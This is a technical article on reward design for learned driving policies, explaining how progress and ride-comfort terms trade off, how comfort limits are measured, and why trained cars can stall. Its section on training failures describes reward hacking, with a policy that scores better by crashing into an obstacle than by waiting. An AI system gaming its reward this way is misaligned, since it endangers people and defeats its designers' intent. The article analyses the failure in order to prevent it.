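# Forward progress against ride comfort in learned driving policies

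## Progress, comfort and reward in a learned driving policy

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving system that turns what the car observes into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can write it by hand as a set of rules or have a computer learn it, in which case the policy is a function with adjustable numbers, nearly always a neural network. Reinforcement learning is one way to set those numbers. The policy drives, usually in a simulator, while a formula called the reward function scores each moment of driving, and a training algorithm shifts the policy towards behaviour that scores higher. Reward functions for driving usually reward progress along the route, and many also penalise harsh motion. These two aims conflict because a car arrives sooner if it accelerates and brakes as hard as its tyres allow, whereas it could give a perfectly smooth ride by staying parked.

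### Training by reward

The simulator advances in time steps of, for instance, a tenth of a second. At each step, the policy receives an observation (the car's speed, the lane ahead and nearby vehicles) and outputs an action. The simulator then returns the next observation and a number called the reward. The car the policy controls is called the ego vehicle. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the key concepts of reinforcement learning, defines the return as the sum of the rewards over a whole run, and the aim of training as finding the policy with the highest expected return.

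The sum is usually discounted. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ just below 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a paper on learning to drive from stored data, sets γ to 0.99 with steps of 0.1 seconds. A reward one second away then keeps about 90 percent of its value and a reward ten seconds away about 37 percent, though the paper adds up only 3.2 seconds at a time. Discounting matters for a car about to pull away because the jolt of starting comes at once and counts almost in full, while the resulting progress comes later and counts for less.

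A policy can only learn from actions that it has tried, so training adds noise. In the common Gaussian version, the network outputs an average action, such as an acceleration, and the car carries out that value plus a random deviation. Training makes a deviation more likely if it leads to a better return than expected, and less likely otherwise. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes these changes in small steps. It divides each action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio more than 10 or 20 percent away from 1. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) gives these as the typical settings.

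An episode is one run from start to finish. Delavari and her co-authors reviewed about 100 papers and listed the events that end an episode: a collision, arrival, leaving the road, or a timer running out. Eleven of the papers also end the episode when the car has hardly moved for a set time, often 30 to 60 seconds, which suggests that cars failing to move is a common problem. Ending the episode removes any later rewards and penalties the policy would have received.

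Imitation learning needs no reward function. The network learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations, including their smooth driving style, to the extent that they had one. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) explain in *CaRL* that its weakness is a mismatch between training and use. The network trains only on recorded situations, but on the road each small error carries the car slightly outside them, and the errors compound. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the consequences of its own mistakes. But the policy has no human example to follow, so it can lack any property of human driving that the reward omits. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Comfort by Construction* that when the simulator does not limit acceleration and jerk, trained policies improve their safety scores with abrupt last-second manoeuvres far outside the range of human driving.

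To practise on its own mistakes, a policy needs a closed-loop simulation, where its actions determine what it meets next. CARLA (Car Learning to Act) is an open-source simulator of invented towns and highways, built on a video-game engine. nuPlan starts from recordings of everyday traffic. Its other road users either repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does, which is called log replay, or react to the ego vehicle. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is a large collection of short traffic scenes that the robotaxi company Waymo recorded on public roads, and Waymax is Waymo's simulator for driving inside those scenes.

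### Putting progress into numbers

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that progress has no standard definition. Designers have tried many, the most literal being a single reward on arrival. An untrained policy hardly ever arrives, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Most designs therefore give a small reward at every step.

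Distance covered and current speed are the usual proxies for progress, but both can reward a car for driving away from its destination. Rewarding a reduction in straight-line distance to the goal is also unreliable, because roads bend and the right route may lead away from the goal for a while. Abouelazm and his co-authors favour distance along the route instead. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a similar measure. It projects the car's position onto the centreline of the lane and rewards the advance since the last step, but only if the car is heading the right way. It also adds a reward for speed as a fraction of 80 km/h.

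The reward can also depend on speed relative to a target. In *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026), the speed term runs from −1 at the task's lowest speed to +1 at its highest, so a car halfway between them earns nothing and a slower one receives a negative reward. Other designs penalise any deviation from a desired speed, typically the speed limit, even when traffic or weather makes that speed impossible.

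Route completion is the share of the planned route that the car has covered. It is used both as a measure of success and as a reward. CARLA's driving score, for example, multiplies route completion by a penalty for each infraction and does not include ride comfort. The total reward from route completion is fixed, because the car can cover at most 100 percent of the route.

The crudest progress signal is binary: it gives a fixed reward if the car has moved forward since the last step and zero otherwise. It is easy to compute, and its scale is hard to get wrong. But a car creeping at 1 metre per second receives the same reward per step as one travelling at 15 metres per second.

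### Putting comfort into numbers

Passengers feel acceleration, the rate at which speed changes, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, but not speed itself. Jerk is measured in metres per second cubed. For example, a driver braking to a stop from 10 m/s (36 km/h) might build up the braking over one second, hold it for four, and ease off over the last one.

| Phase | Position | Speed | Acceleration | Jerk |
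|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 s | 0 to 9.7 m | 10 to 9 m/s | 0 to −2 m/s² | −2 m/s³ |
| 1 to 5 s | 9.7 to 29.7 m | 9 to 1 m/s | −2 m/s² | 0 |
| 5 to 6 s | 29.7 to 30 m | 1 to 0 m/s | −2 to 0 m/s² | +2 m/s³ |

If the car instead applies the same braking force within a single step of 0.1 seconds and releases it just as suddenly, it stops in 25 metres. Its strongest deceleration is still 2 m/s², but the jerk at the start and end of braking is 20 m/s³, ten times as high as in the gentler stop, and the passengers' heads nod forward and snap back. Because the car needs less distance to stop, it can hold full speed for 5 metres longer and reach the same stopping line half a second earlier. A reward function that rewards progress and has no comfort term will therefore favour the harsher stop.

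A comfort term can be a penalty that grows with the harshness of the motion, and its exact formula matters. The overtaking paper subtracts an amount proportional to the change in acceleration from one step to the next. Under that formula, the gentle and abrupt onsets of braking receive the same total penalty before discounting, because ten changes of 0.2 m/s² add up to one change of 2 m/s². *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) subtracts the square of the jerk in its comfort mode. The gentle onset then receives a penalty of 10 × 4 = 40 and the abrupt one 400, which favors spreading the change out.

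Designers can also apply the comfort penalty only when acceleration or jerk exceeds a set limit, or replace it with a bonus for every step within the limits. While the car is moving, a bonus and a penalty of equal size make the same difference in reward between smooth and harsh driving. A car that stands still, however, incurs no penalty but receives the bonus.

Exploration noise also causes jerk. Suppose the policy sets the acceleration, with noise of 0.5 m/s² (one standard deviation) drawn afresh every 0.1 seconds. Two successive commands will then typically differ by about 0.7 m/s², which produces a jerk of about 7 m/s³ even if the policy's average action never changes. Every policy therefore gives a rough ride early in training, regardless of what it eventually learns.

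Delavari and her co-authors list the CARLA papers that use each kind of reward term. The following counts of those papers show how common each kind is.

| Reward term | What it concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | safety | 72 |
| Speed control | progress | 59 |
| Reaching the goal | progress | 26 |
| Steering cost | comfort | 21 |
| Distance travelled | progress | 14 |
| Braking cost or reward | comfort | 5 |
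| Jerk penalty | comfort | 4 |

Almost all of these reward functions include some form of progress, while their comfort terms mostly encourage steady steering. A steering penalty does not discourage the braking in the example above. The smaller review by Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, which is not confined to CARLA, shows a similar pattern. Three of its papers penalise jerk, six penalise strong acceleration, and nine have no comfort term.

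### Sums and products

A training algorithm needs one number per step, so the designer has to combine the reward terms, usually by adding them. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed use a plain sum, in which every term has the same weight, and that many others use a sum with hand-chosen weights. The designer can instead multiply the terms together, with progress as the base amount and comfort as a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces it.

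A small example shows how much the sum and the product can differ. *Driving is a Game* (2025), a paper on planning around the predicted moves of other drivers, weights progress at 0.9 and comfort at 0.15, and the sum here uses those weights. The product uses the comfort factor from *Beyond Policy Support*, which never falls below 0.5. Both score three ways of driving, with progress and comfort each rated from 0 to 1.

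| Driving | Progress | Comfort | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and harsh | 1.0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Slower and smooth | 0.8 | 1 | 0.72 + 0.15 = 0.87 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 |
| Standing still | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 × 1 = 0 |

Harsh driving scores narrowly highest under the sum, and a comfort weight of 0.2 would reverse the order. The sum also gives the stationary car a reward of 0.15 at every step of the episode. Under the product, a stationary car gets no reward, however smooth its ride, because its progress is zero.

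If a reward multiplies progress by a comfort factor that can fall to 0, the noisy policy at the start of training could get no reward whatever it did, and so could not learn to move forward. Jaeger and colleagues, who use a product reward of this kind, therefore keep the factor above 0. But this floor also limits the penalty for discomfort. With a floor of 0.5, even the harshest ride loses only half the progress reward, so any harsh manoeuvre that more than doubles progress still increases the total. The two methods can also be combined, as in *Beyond Policy Support*, which multiplies six factors and then subtracts penalties for near-collisions and for leaving the drivable area.

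### Three ways for training to go wrong

When a trained car stands at a green light or lurches through traffic, the cause can lie in quite different places.

Sometimes unwanted behaviour earns a higher reward than the wanted behaviour, which leads to reward hacking. Abouelazm and colleagues recount an example from earlier work by Knox and others, in which an obstacle blocks the road and the reward function penalises the car for every moment without progress. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per second for waiting and 50 points for a collision, which ends the episode. If the obstacle stays for more than 50 seconds, the car loses fewer points by crashing into it than by waiting. More training will not help, because a better algorithm would only find the crash more reliably.

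In other cases good driving would earn the highest reward, but training never reaches it because the policy has settled in a local optimum, where every small change makes the behaviour worse even though a much better behaviour exists further away. Standing still can be a local optimum. A slight press on the throttle causes jerk at once and perhaps a collision soon after, while the large reward for finishing the route requires thousands of decent actions in a row. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* warns that PPO can get trapped in local optima because the policy becomes less random during training and tries fewer alternatives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that follows slow traffic indefinitely. It links this behaviour to reward shaping, the practice of adding terms that guide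 learning but are not themselves the goal, such as a reward for staying in the centre of the lane. More exploration or different training settings may get the policy out of a local optimum without any change to the reward.

A policy that neither exploits its reward nor gets stuck can still make a trade-off that nobody intended. With weights of 0.9 for progress and 0.15 for comfort, complete comfort is worth one sixth of complete progress, so a policy trained on that sum will give up all of its smoothness for a 17-percentage-point gain in progress. Units can hide the trade-off. In the comfort mode with the squared jerk, speed earns at most 1.5 points per step. If jerk enters that formula in metres per second cubed, the gentle braking described above incurs a penalty of 4 points per step while it builds up, and so does pulling away just as gently.

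An unintended trade-off differs from reward hacking only in degree, but a calculation can distinguish a local optimum from both. The designer takes a run of the desired driving, from a human or a rule-based controller, and computes its return under the same reward. If that return is lower than the trained policy's, the reward is at fault, and if it is higher, training has fallen short. Identifying an unintended trade-off takes a further experiment, in which the designer changes the reward weights and checks whether the driving changes. *Driving is a Game* includes such an experiment. On Test14-hard, a benchmark of difficult scenarios, different weights made little difference to the planner's performance, but removing a term altogether hurt it, and removing the progress term hurt it most. This is reassuring about the score, but two policies with the same score can still give their passengers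 very different rides.

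## How ride comfort is measured, and what the limits miss

A comfort term needs numbers that separate a smooth ride from a rough one. Designers have taken these numbers from surveys of train and bus passengers, laboratory experiments and recordings of human drivers. The numbers differ widely, partly because the researchers studied different people and calculated jerk in different ways.

### Where the limits come from

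*Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) reviews the oldest figures, which come from public transport. In a 1976 survey, Hoberock judged that steady accelerations of 1.08 to 1.47 m/s² were probably acceptable and that jerk above 2.94 m/s³ was unlikely to be acceptable. In 1984, Andersson and Nilstam found that walking passengers on Swedish trains tolerated the least acceleration and jerk, standing passengers somewhat more, and seated passengers the most. ISO 22179, an international standard for adaptive cruise control, is more permissive. It allows accelerations of 2 to 4 m/s² and decelerations of 3.5 to 5 m/s², depending on speed, but gives no empirical grounds for these values.

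Bae, Moon and colleagues turned such figures into profiles for self-driving cars in *Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar* (2020). Their Occupant's Preference Metric limits acceleration, braking, lateral acceleration, longitudinal jerk and lateral jerk. It has three profiles, for public transport, normal driving and aggressive driving, and all five limits loosen from one to the next. According to Rothenhäusler and colleagues, who later enforced the normal and aggressive profiles on a policy's controls, the public-transport profile is based on data about freestanding passengers losing their balance, the normal profile on thresholds for seated occupants, and the aggressive profile on the extremes of observed human driving. The aggressive limits therefore reflect how people drive, which may be rougher than their passengers would like. Both the normal and aggressive profiles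 allow harder braking than acceleration.

nuPlan's designers also started from drivers and chose their limits from the human trajectories in their dataset. Jaeger and colleagues list these limits next to the ones that they set themselves for CARLA. In the table, yaw is the car's rotation about its vertical axis, and jerk magnitude combines longitudinal and lateral jerk into one number.

| Quantity | nuPlan | CARLA |
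|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | −4.05 to 2.40 m/s² | −20 to 10 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | ±4.89 m/s² | ±9 m/s² |
| Longitudinal jerk | ±4.13 m/s³ | ±30 m/s³ |
| Jerk magnitude | 8.37 m/s³ | 30 m/s³ |
| Yaw rate | ±0.95 rad/s | ±1.0 rad/s |
| Yaw acceleration | ±1.93 rad/s² | ±3.0 rad/s² |

The CARLA limits are not based on human data. Jaeger and colleagues kept them loose so that the policy could meet them, and they suggest that future work tighten them. Of the two stops from 10 m/s described earlier, the gentle one, with a jerk of 2 m/s³, passes both the nuPlan and CARLA limits. The abrupt one, with a jerk of 20 m/s³, fails in nuPlan but passes in CARLA.

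### What passengers report

De Winkel and his co-authors also ran their own experiment. They seated 23 university staff and students, with an average age of 28.8, in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform. The participants kept their eyes closed while the platform made 136 short movements, or pulses, forwards, backwards, left and right. In each pulse, the car accelerated one way, then equally hard the other way, and came to rest. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerk from 1 to 15 m/s³. After each pulse, the participants rated their discomfort relative to a reference pulse worth 100. At the end, they assigned numbers to seven verbal ratings from "excellent" to "terrible", which let the researchers put all the answers on one scale.

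Discomfort rose with peak acceleration, and how much it rose depended on the direction of motion. But higher jerk made the acceleration pulses more comfortable.

The shape of the pulses may explain much of this result. A sinusoidal pulse with peak acceleration A and duration T has a peak jerk of 2πA/T, so at a given peak acceleration, a higher jerk requires a shorter pulse. At 0.4 m/s², a pulse with a peak jerk of 1 m/s³ lasts 2.5 seconds and moves the passenger 40 centimetres. At 15 m/s³, it lasts 0.17 seconds and moves the passenger less than 2 millimetres. Participants may have preferred the smaller movement. The result shows that peak jerk alone is a poor guide to discomfort, but it does not imply that a car should brake abruptly, because a real stop holds its deceleration for several seconds however it begins.

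*Control Method of Autonomous Vehicle Considering Compatibility of Riding Comfort* suggests the opposite. It reports that in a lane-change experiment, comfort depended more on jerk than on acceleration, and also on the pattern of the trajectory. The two findings are compatible. A lane change has to cover a fixed distance sideways, so higher jerk comes with a harsher manoeuvre, whereas in the simulator it came with a smaller one. For example, moving over by 3.5 metres in 4 seconds with a sinusoidal lateral acceleration requires a peak acceleration of 1.4 m/s² and a peak jerk of 2.2 m/s³. Doing it in 3 seconds raises these values to 2.4 m/s² and 5.1 m/s³.

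nuPlan's limits fit the simulator results badly. All 136 pulses stayed within its acceleration limits, although discomfort rose steadily with acceleration over that range. A policy that is penalised only for exceeding the limits has no reason to accelerate at 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². Meanwhile, the forward and backward pulses with jerks of 8 and 15 m/s³ broke the longitudinal jerk limit, even though higher jerk tended to make a pulse more comfortable.

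Some reward designers have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same experiment. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (Kumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a reason to reduce jerk. Its reward weights the jerk penalty at 2 and the acceleration penalty at 0.3. The jerk penalty is the fourth root of the ratio of the jerk to the largest jerk possible in the simulator. That maximum is 150 m/s³, which corresponds to a switch from full braking to full acceleration in one 0.04-second step.

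A fourth root rises steeply at first and then flattens, so many small changes incur a larger penalty than a single large change with the same total. If the car begins braking at 2 m/s² within a single step, the unweighted penalty is 0.76. If it builds up the same braking over one second, the penalty is 0.34 on each of 25 steps, or 8.5 in total. The formula therefore penalises a gentle onset more than a jolt, the opposite of a squared-jerk penalty. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless report that the trained policies drove with less jerk than the human drivers in the data.

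### What the limits leave out

Motion sickness has a different cause from the discomfort of a jolt. De Winkel and colleagues attribute it to slow movements that continue for a long time, and say it causes fatigue and poorer mental performance as well as nausea. Suppose a car following another keeps speeding up and slowing down, with its acceleration swinging between +0.5 and −0.5 m/s² every five seconds. Its peak jerk is 0.63 m/s³, less than a sixth of nuPlan's longitudinal limit, and its speed stays within 0.4 m/s of the average. Each moment of this ride counts as comfortable, but an hour of it could make a passenger ill. To discourage this, a reward would have to depend on the last several seconds of motion. The usual training scenes, which last 9 seconds in the Waymo data and 15 in nuPlan, are also far too short for sickness to develop.

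Passengers also mind braking less when they can see the reason for it. *Control for a Comfortable Ride in Reverse Driving* (2016), a paper on automated parking, explains that an automated system can feel wrong to the driver when the car accelerates or brakes too strongly, or when it does so at a different time than the driver intended. An acceleration limit deals only with excessive strength. Braking at 2 m/s² for a red light earns the same comfort reward as braking equally hard on an empty road for no visible reason. The simulator experiment could not measure this difference because the participants had their eyes closed.

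People also prefer different driving styles. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) measured how 62 drivers in Germany took curves on rural roads, to help adapt automated steering to the individual. It notes that current driving functions have fixed parameters, although there is no general agreement on how an automated car should drive. But the study measured drivers, and someone who corners fast may still dislike fast cornering as a passenger. The profiles of Bae and colleagues allow for different tastes, but someone has to choose the right profile for each passenger.

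Finally, comfort limits don't measure the delay they cause. A car with an acceleration limit a and a jerk limit j needs v/a + a/j seconds to reach speed v from rest, provided v is high enough for it to reach the acceleration limit. During that time it covers half the distance it would have at speed v, so it loses v/(2a) + a/(2j) seconds. The same formula applies to braking.

At 50 km/h, a car that keeps to Hoberock's upper figures for acceleration and jerk, 1.47 m/s² and 2.94 m/s³, loses about 10 seconds at every stop, not counting the time it spends standing. A car that fully uses nuPlan's longitudinal limits loses about 5.4 seconds. The acceleration limit causes nearly all of the loss in both cases. Halving Hoberock's jerk limit would add only half a second per stop. In ordinary driving, then, progress conflicts mainly with low acceleration, and a strict jerk limit adds little delay, though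 in an emergency the half second could determine whether the car hits an obstacle.

### How the calculation inflates jerk

Simulators usually calculate jerk by subtracting the previous acceleration from the current one and dividing by the time step, so the result depends on the length of the step. If a policy changes its commanded acceleration by 0.5 m/s² and the simulated car responds at once, the jerk is 5 m/s³ with steps of 0.1 seconds and 12.5 m/s³ with the 0.04-second steps that Kumar and colleagues use. The first value is slightly above nuPlan's longitudinal limit, and the second is three times the limit.

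Measurement errors make the problem worse in recorded driving. Calculating jerk from speed takes two rounds of subtraction and division by the time step, Δt, and each round magnifies the errors. If the errors are independent from one step to the next, the typical error in jerk is √6/Δt² times the typical error in speed, a factor of about 245 for steps of 0.1 seconds. An error of 3 centimetres per second in speed then becomes an error of about 7 m/s³ in jerk, well above the longitudinal limit of 4.13 m/s³. If jerk is calculated from position instead, an error of 1 centimetre becomes one of about 45 m/s³.

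Researchers therefore smooth the data first, but smoothing can remove real jolts along with the noise. De Winkel and colleagues cite a study of everyday driving in which Feng and others smoothed the acceleration over a one-second window and found that only 1 percent of jerk values exceeded 2.6 m/s³. Averaging over one second would give both the gentle and the abrupt stop described earlier a peak jerk of 2 m/s³. De Winkel and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had lost uncomfortable jerks in this way, so they tested values of up to 15 m/s³.

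The choice of filter can also change the limit. In research on Swedish trains, Förstberg found that 20 percent of passengers reported discomfort at a lateral acceleration of 0.84 m/s² and a jerk of 0.42 m/s³. With a different combination of filters, the corresponding values were 0.52 m/s² and 1.18 m/s³. A jerk limit is therefore meaningful only for data sampled and filtered in the same way as the data used to set it.

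### Human drivers under nuPlan's limits

In *V-Max*, a framework for training and testing driving policies in the Waymax simulator, Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) applied nuPlan's comfort limits to the human trajectories in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Only 40 percent of the trajectories counted as comfortable. The share rose to 82 percent after they removed the jerk magnitude test, because they found that its calculation produced unrealistic values. They add that the share should ideally be close to 100 percent and that the metric needs further investigation.

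Human driving scores much higher in nuPlan, where Jaeger and colleagues replayed the recorded human trajectories and obtained a comfort score of about 99 out of 100. A high score is expected because the limits came from this kind of data, but the drop to 40 percent is too large to attribute to rougher drivers without further evidence.

Noise is a more likely explanation. The trajectories that account for the difference between 40 and 82 percent failed only on jerk magnitude. Their longitudinal jerk stayed below 4.13 m/s³ while the total exceeded 8.37 m/s³, so their sideways jerk must have been roughly 7 m/s³ or more. For a car travelling at 10 m/s, random errors of 0.3 degrees in the recorded direction of travel are enough to produce sideways jerk of around 13 m/s³. Each trajectory also passes or fails as a whole. If one step above the limit is enough to fail, and noise pushes each of 80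 steps over it with an independent probability of 1 percent, then 55 percent of smooth trajectories will fail. The 18 percent that still failed after the change may include both noise and some driving that really was harsh.

Designers who base a reward on these limits should therefore first score human driving the same way. A policy that scores 80 percent on comfort looks mediocre without that comparison, but human drivers also scored 80 percent in V-Max's final benchmark.

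Exploration noise affects the reward during training. At the level in the earlier example, it would push longitudinal jerk past nuPlan's limit on more than half of all steps, so early in training a bonus for staying within the limits would depend largely on chance. The noise in the recordings does not affect the reward, because the simulator knows the ego vehicle's motion exactly.

The way a reward counts violations can weaken the signal further. In the nuPlan version of Jaeger and colleagues' reward, breaking any of the six limits reduces the progress reward by one twelfth until the end of the episode. Once a random jolt has broken a limit, breaking the same limit again brings no further penalty. Their trained policy still reached a comfort score of 89 in nuPlan, so the signal was weak at worst.

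Charraut and colleagues removed the limit on jerk magnitude from the test before using a comfort bonus in one of their training rewards. None of nuPlan's other limits applies directly to lateral jerk. The limit on yaw acceleration restricts it to some extent, but a car travelling at 10 m/s can still reach a lateral jerk of about 19 m/s³, more than twice the limit they removed. It can sustain this for a quarter of a second before reaching the limit on lateral acceleration, which is long enough for a sharp turn of the steering wheel. Smoothing the recorded trajectories and keeping the limit would have prevented this, but might have hidden some real jolts.

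## When standing still earns more than moving

A parked car gives a perfectly smooth ride, so a heavy enough comfort penalty can teach a policy never to move, depending on the formula. Under one common formula, moving off gently scores higher in theory than standing still, whatever the penalty's weight. Trained policies can still stall at weights far below any that would make standing still optimal, because exploration makes their early driving rough.

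### A break-even weight

Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021), in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, trained one policy for open roads and another for following a car. At each step of 0.1 seconds, the open-road policy receives the reward

r = v / v_des − w × (jerk / 2 m/s³)²

Here v is the car's speed, v_des is the desired speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h), and w is the weight of the comfort penalty. The speed term rises to 1 at 15 m/s and drops to 0 above it. Hart and colleagues regard 2 m/s³ as the limit of comfortable jerk. A jerk of that size subtracts w points per step, and standing still earns exactly 0.

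The following calculation uses the paper's formula but does not appear in the paper. Suppose the car pulls away with a jerk of +0.5 m/s³ for about 5.5 seconds, then −0.5 m/s³ for another 5.5 seconds, which brings the acceleration back to zero. The car then holds a speed of 15 m/s. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the paper's 50-second episodes, the speed term adds up to about 58 points. The jerk penalty is 0.0625w per step during the first 11 seconds and zero afterwards, or about 4.1w in total. The return is therefore 58 − 4.1w, so this start earns more than standing still as long as w is below about 14.

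The break-even weight is high because steady cruising involves no jerk. The car incurs the jerk penalty once, when it pulls away, and then earns the speed reward at every step. Hart and colleagues set w to 0.004, which is 3,500 times lower than the break-even weight.

Their other settings are less favourable to moving. They use a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward ten seconds away keeps less than 1 percent of its value and the cruising after the start hardly counts. They also limit acceleration to 2 m/s², while the start described above peaks at 2.7 m/s². The next table therefore adds two gentler starts and shows the break-even weight under both discount factors.

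| Jerk while pulling away | Time to reach 15 m/s | Peak acceleration | Break-even weight at 0.99 | Break-even weight at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 m/s³ | 11 s | 2.7 m/s² | 14 | 1.8 |
| ±0.27 m/s³ | 15 s | 2.0 m/s² | 35 | 3.6 |
| ±0.05 m/s³ | 35 s | 0.9 m/s² | 360 | 20 |

Gentler starts have higher break-even weights because the formula squares the jerk. Halving the jerk at every moment halves the car's speed and its speed reward but cuts the penalty to a quarter. So for any weight, some start is gentle enough to earn more than standing still, and a very large weight makes the car sluggish rather than stationary. At a weight of 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the highest-reward scaled-down version of the slowest start in the table would bring the car to only 2.7 m/s after 35 seconds.

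A penalty proportional to the jerk itself, like the one in the overtaking paper described earlier, has no such safeguard, because halving the jerk halves both the reward and the penalty. If Hart and colleagues' formula lacked the square, the best policy for a car at rest would be to stand still once the penalty's weight exceeded about 13 at a discount factor of 0.99, or about 0.5 at 0.95.

### Why a policy can stall at a low weight

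Training tests small random variations on the policy's current behavior. These variations are jerky, so training does not compare a smooth eleven-second start with standing still.

Suppose a stationary car accelerates at 1 m/s² for a single step and then releases the accelerator. The acceleration jumps from 0 to 1 m/s² and back, which gives a jerk of 10 m/s³ each way. Each jolt subtracts 25w points, so at a weight of w = 1 the car loses about 50 points. It gains 0.1 m/s of speed, which would earn only 0.66 points at a discount factor of 0.99, even if the car kept that speed until the end of the episode. At this weight, such a brief push increases the total reward only if the acceleration is below about 0.013 m/s². That is far below the usual size of exploration noise, so the policy is very unlikely to discover the gentle start that makes moving worthwhile.

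At Hart and colleagues' weight of 0.004, the penalty for the same push is 0.2 points, less than the push earns. With their discount factor of 0.95, however, the push earns only 0.13 points, less than the penalty, although a push half as strong still earns more than it loses. Their weight is therefore low enough for small experiments with the accelerator to gain points overall, but with less margin than the break-even weights in the table might suggest.

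Noise also reduces the reward for cruising. If each step adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of σ m/s² to the policy's acceleration, the expected jerk penalty is 50wσ² points per step. At the 0.5 m/s² used in earlier examples, the penalty is 12.5w. With a weight of 1, a car cruising at 15 m/s gains 1 point per step for speed and loses 12.5 for jerk. It would do better than a motionless car only if the weight were below 0.08.

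A stationary car can avoid the jerk penalty from noise by braking. Brakes cannot push a car backwards, so if the policy commands −2 m/s² on average, noise of 0.5 m/s² hardly ever makes the car move. If the simulator calculates jerk from the car's actual motion, the penalty is then almost zero, and training will favour harder braking just because it stops noise from moving the car. If the simulator calculates jerk from the commanded acceleration, noise adds as much penalty at a standstill as at speed and gives the policy no reason to prefer parking. The choice between these two calculations, which may be a single line of code, can determine whether the policy learns to drive.

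The training algorithm matters too. Jaeger and colleagues point out that PPO optimises expected performance under the policy's random actions. PPO therefore evaluates the policy on its noisy driving, including every jolt the noise causes. Hart and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return that follows an action if the policy then drives without noise. A random jolt still reduces the reward for the step in which it occurs, but the critic's prediction does not include jolts from later noise.

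Hart and colleagues' exploration noise is also much smoother than noise drawn independently at every step, because each random deviation stays close to the previous one. With their settings, and ignoring the limits on acceleration, it produces about one sixty-seventh of the squared jerk of independent noise with the same overall spread. It also lets the car keep accelerating for several seconds at a time, long enough for the policy to learn that speed earns reward.

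Each training episode also begins at a random speed between 0 and 15 m/s, so the policy can collect the reward for cruising before it has learned to pull away, and the critic can learn that high speed is valuable. The high value estimates can then spread to lower speeds and finally to a standstill.

The trained policies did not stall, and a weight of only 0.004 was enough for a smooth ride. In a test that combined open road and traffic, the car accelerated at its limit of 2 m/s² until it reached 15 m/s, then slowed comfortably behind a stationary car. Its jerk exceeded 1.5 m/s³ only when the car ahead made an emergency stop. Hart and colleagues also had their policy follow a recorded car from a driving experiment in Naples, where it used less acceleration than the human drivers who had followed the same car.

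Part of that smoothness came from other terms in the reward. Hart and colleagues trained three versions of the policy that differed only in their target following gap, which was 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds. The version with the shortest gap accelerated and braked harder than the one with the longest, although the relative weight of the jerk penalty was the same. A car that follows closely has less room to smooth out the movements of the car ahead. Designers who want a gentler ride may therefore do better to increase the following distance than to raise the comfort weight and risk a stall.

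### Rewards without a progress term

The reward functions discussed so far give the car credit for speed. Some others have no term for progress, but a car trained on them may still move if another term penalizes standing still.

Hart and colleagues' car-following reward, for example, has a safety penalty, a jerk penalty and a reward for keeping the right distance from the car ahead, but no reward for speed. The ideal gap is 24.5 metres at 15 m/s and 2 metres at a standstill. For a stationary car, the gap reward falls to zero at 4 metres. When the car ahead drives off, the policy must follow it or lose the reward, so the gap reward also rewards progress as long as there is a car to follow.

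*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used a reward made up of two penalties, with no term for forward progress. One penalty begins when the ego vehicle comes within 1 metre of another vehicle and grows as the distance shrinks. The other begins within 1 metre of the road edge and grows to a maximum of 2 points per step. When neither penalty applies, the reward is zero, the highest possible. Parking in the middle of the lane therefore scores as well as driving faultlessly, and has a higher expected return for a policy that still makes mistakes as it learns.

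Jaeger and colleagues note that always staying stationary would be optimal under this reward if other cars reacted to the ego vehicle. They say Lu and colleagues' policy learned to drive anyway because it was also trained to imitate human drivers and because the other vehicles followed log replay. A car that followed the ego vehicle in the recording will run into it if the ego vehicle stops. This makes stopping more dangerous than it usually is in real traffic, which gives the policy a reason to move even though the reward has no progress term.

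Lu and colleagues intended their policy to learn mostly by imitation. Their training objective adds the expected return to a weighted measure of how closely the policy reproduces human actions, recorded over more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The policy learns to move forward and drive smoothly from the human data, while the reward covers safety. On the hardest scenes, combining the two reduced collisions and departures from the road by 38 percent compared with imitation alone.

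They also trained a policy on the reward without imitation. Instead of stopping, it swerved more than the human drivers, accelerated more abruptly, and often chose the most extreme actions available. This fits a reward that includes neither progress nor comfort in a simulation that punishes stopping. The experiment did not include reactive traffic, so it did not test Jaeger and colleagues' prediction that the car would remain stationary.

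Lu and colleagues explain that the policy is guided by imitation in situations that resemble the recordings and by the reward in unfamiliar ones. But nothing in the reward favours moving, so if the car stops in a situation unlike any in the data, little in its training encourages it to set off again. Their test scenes lasted only ten seconds, too short to show whether a car would remain stuck.

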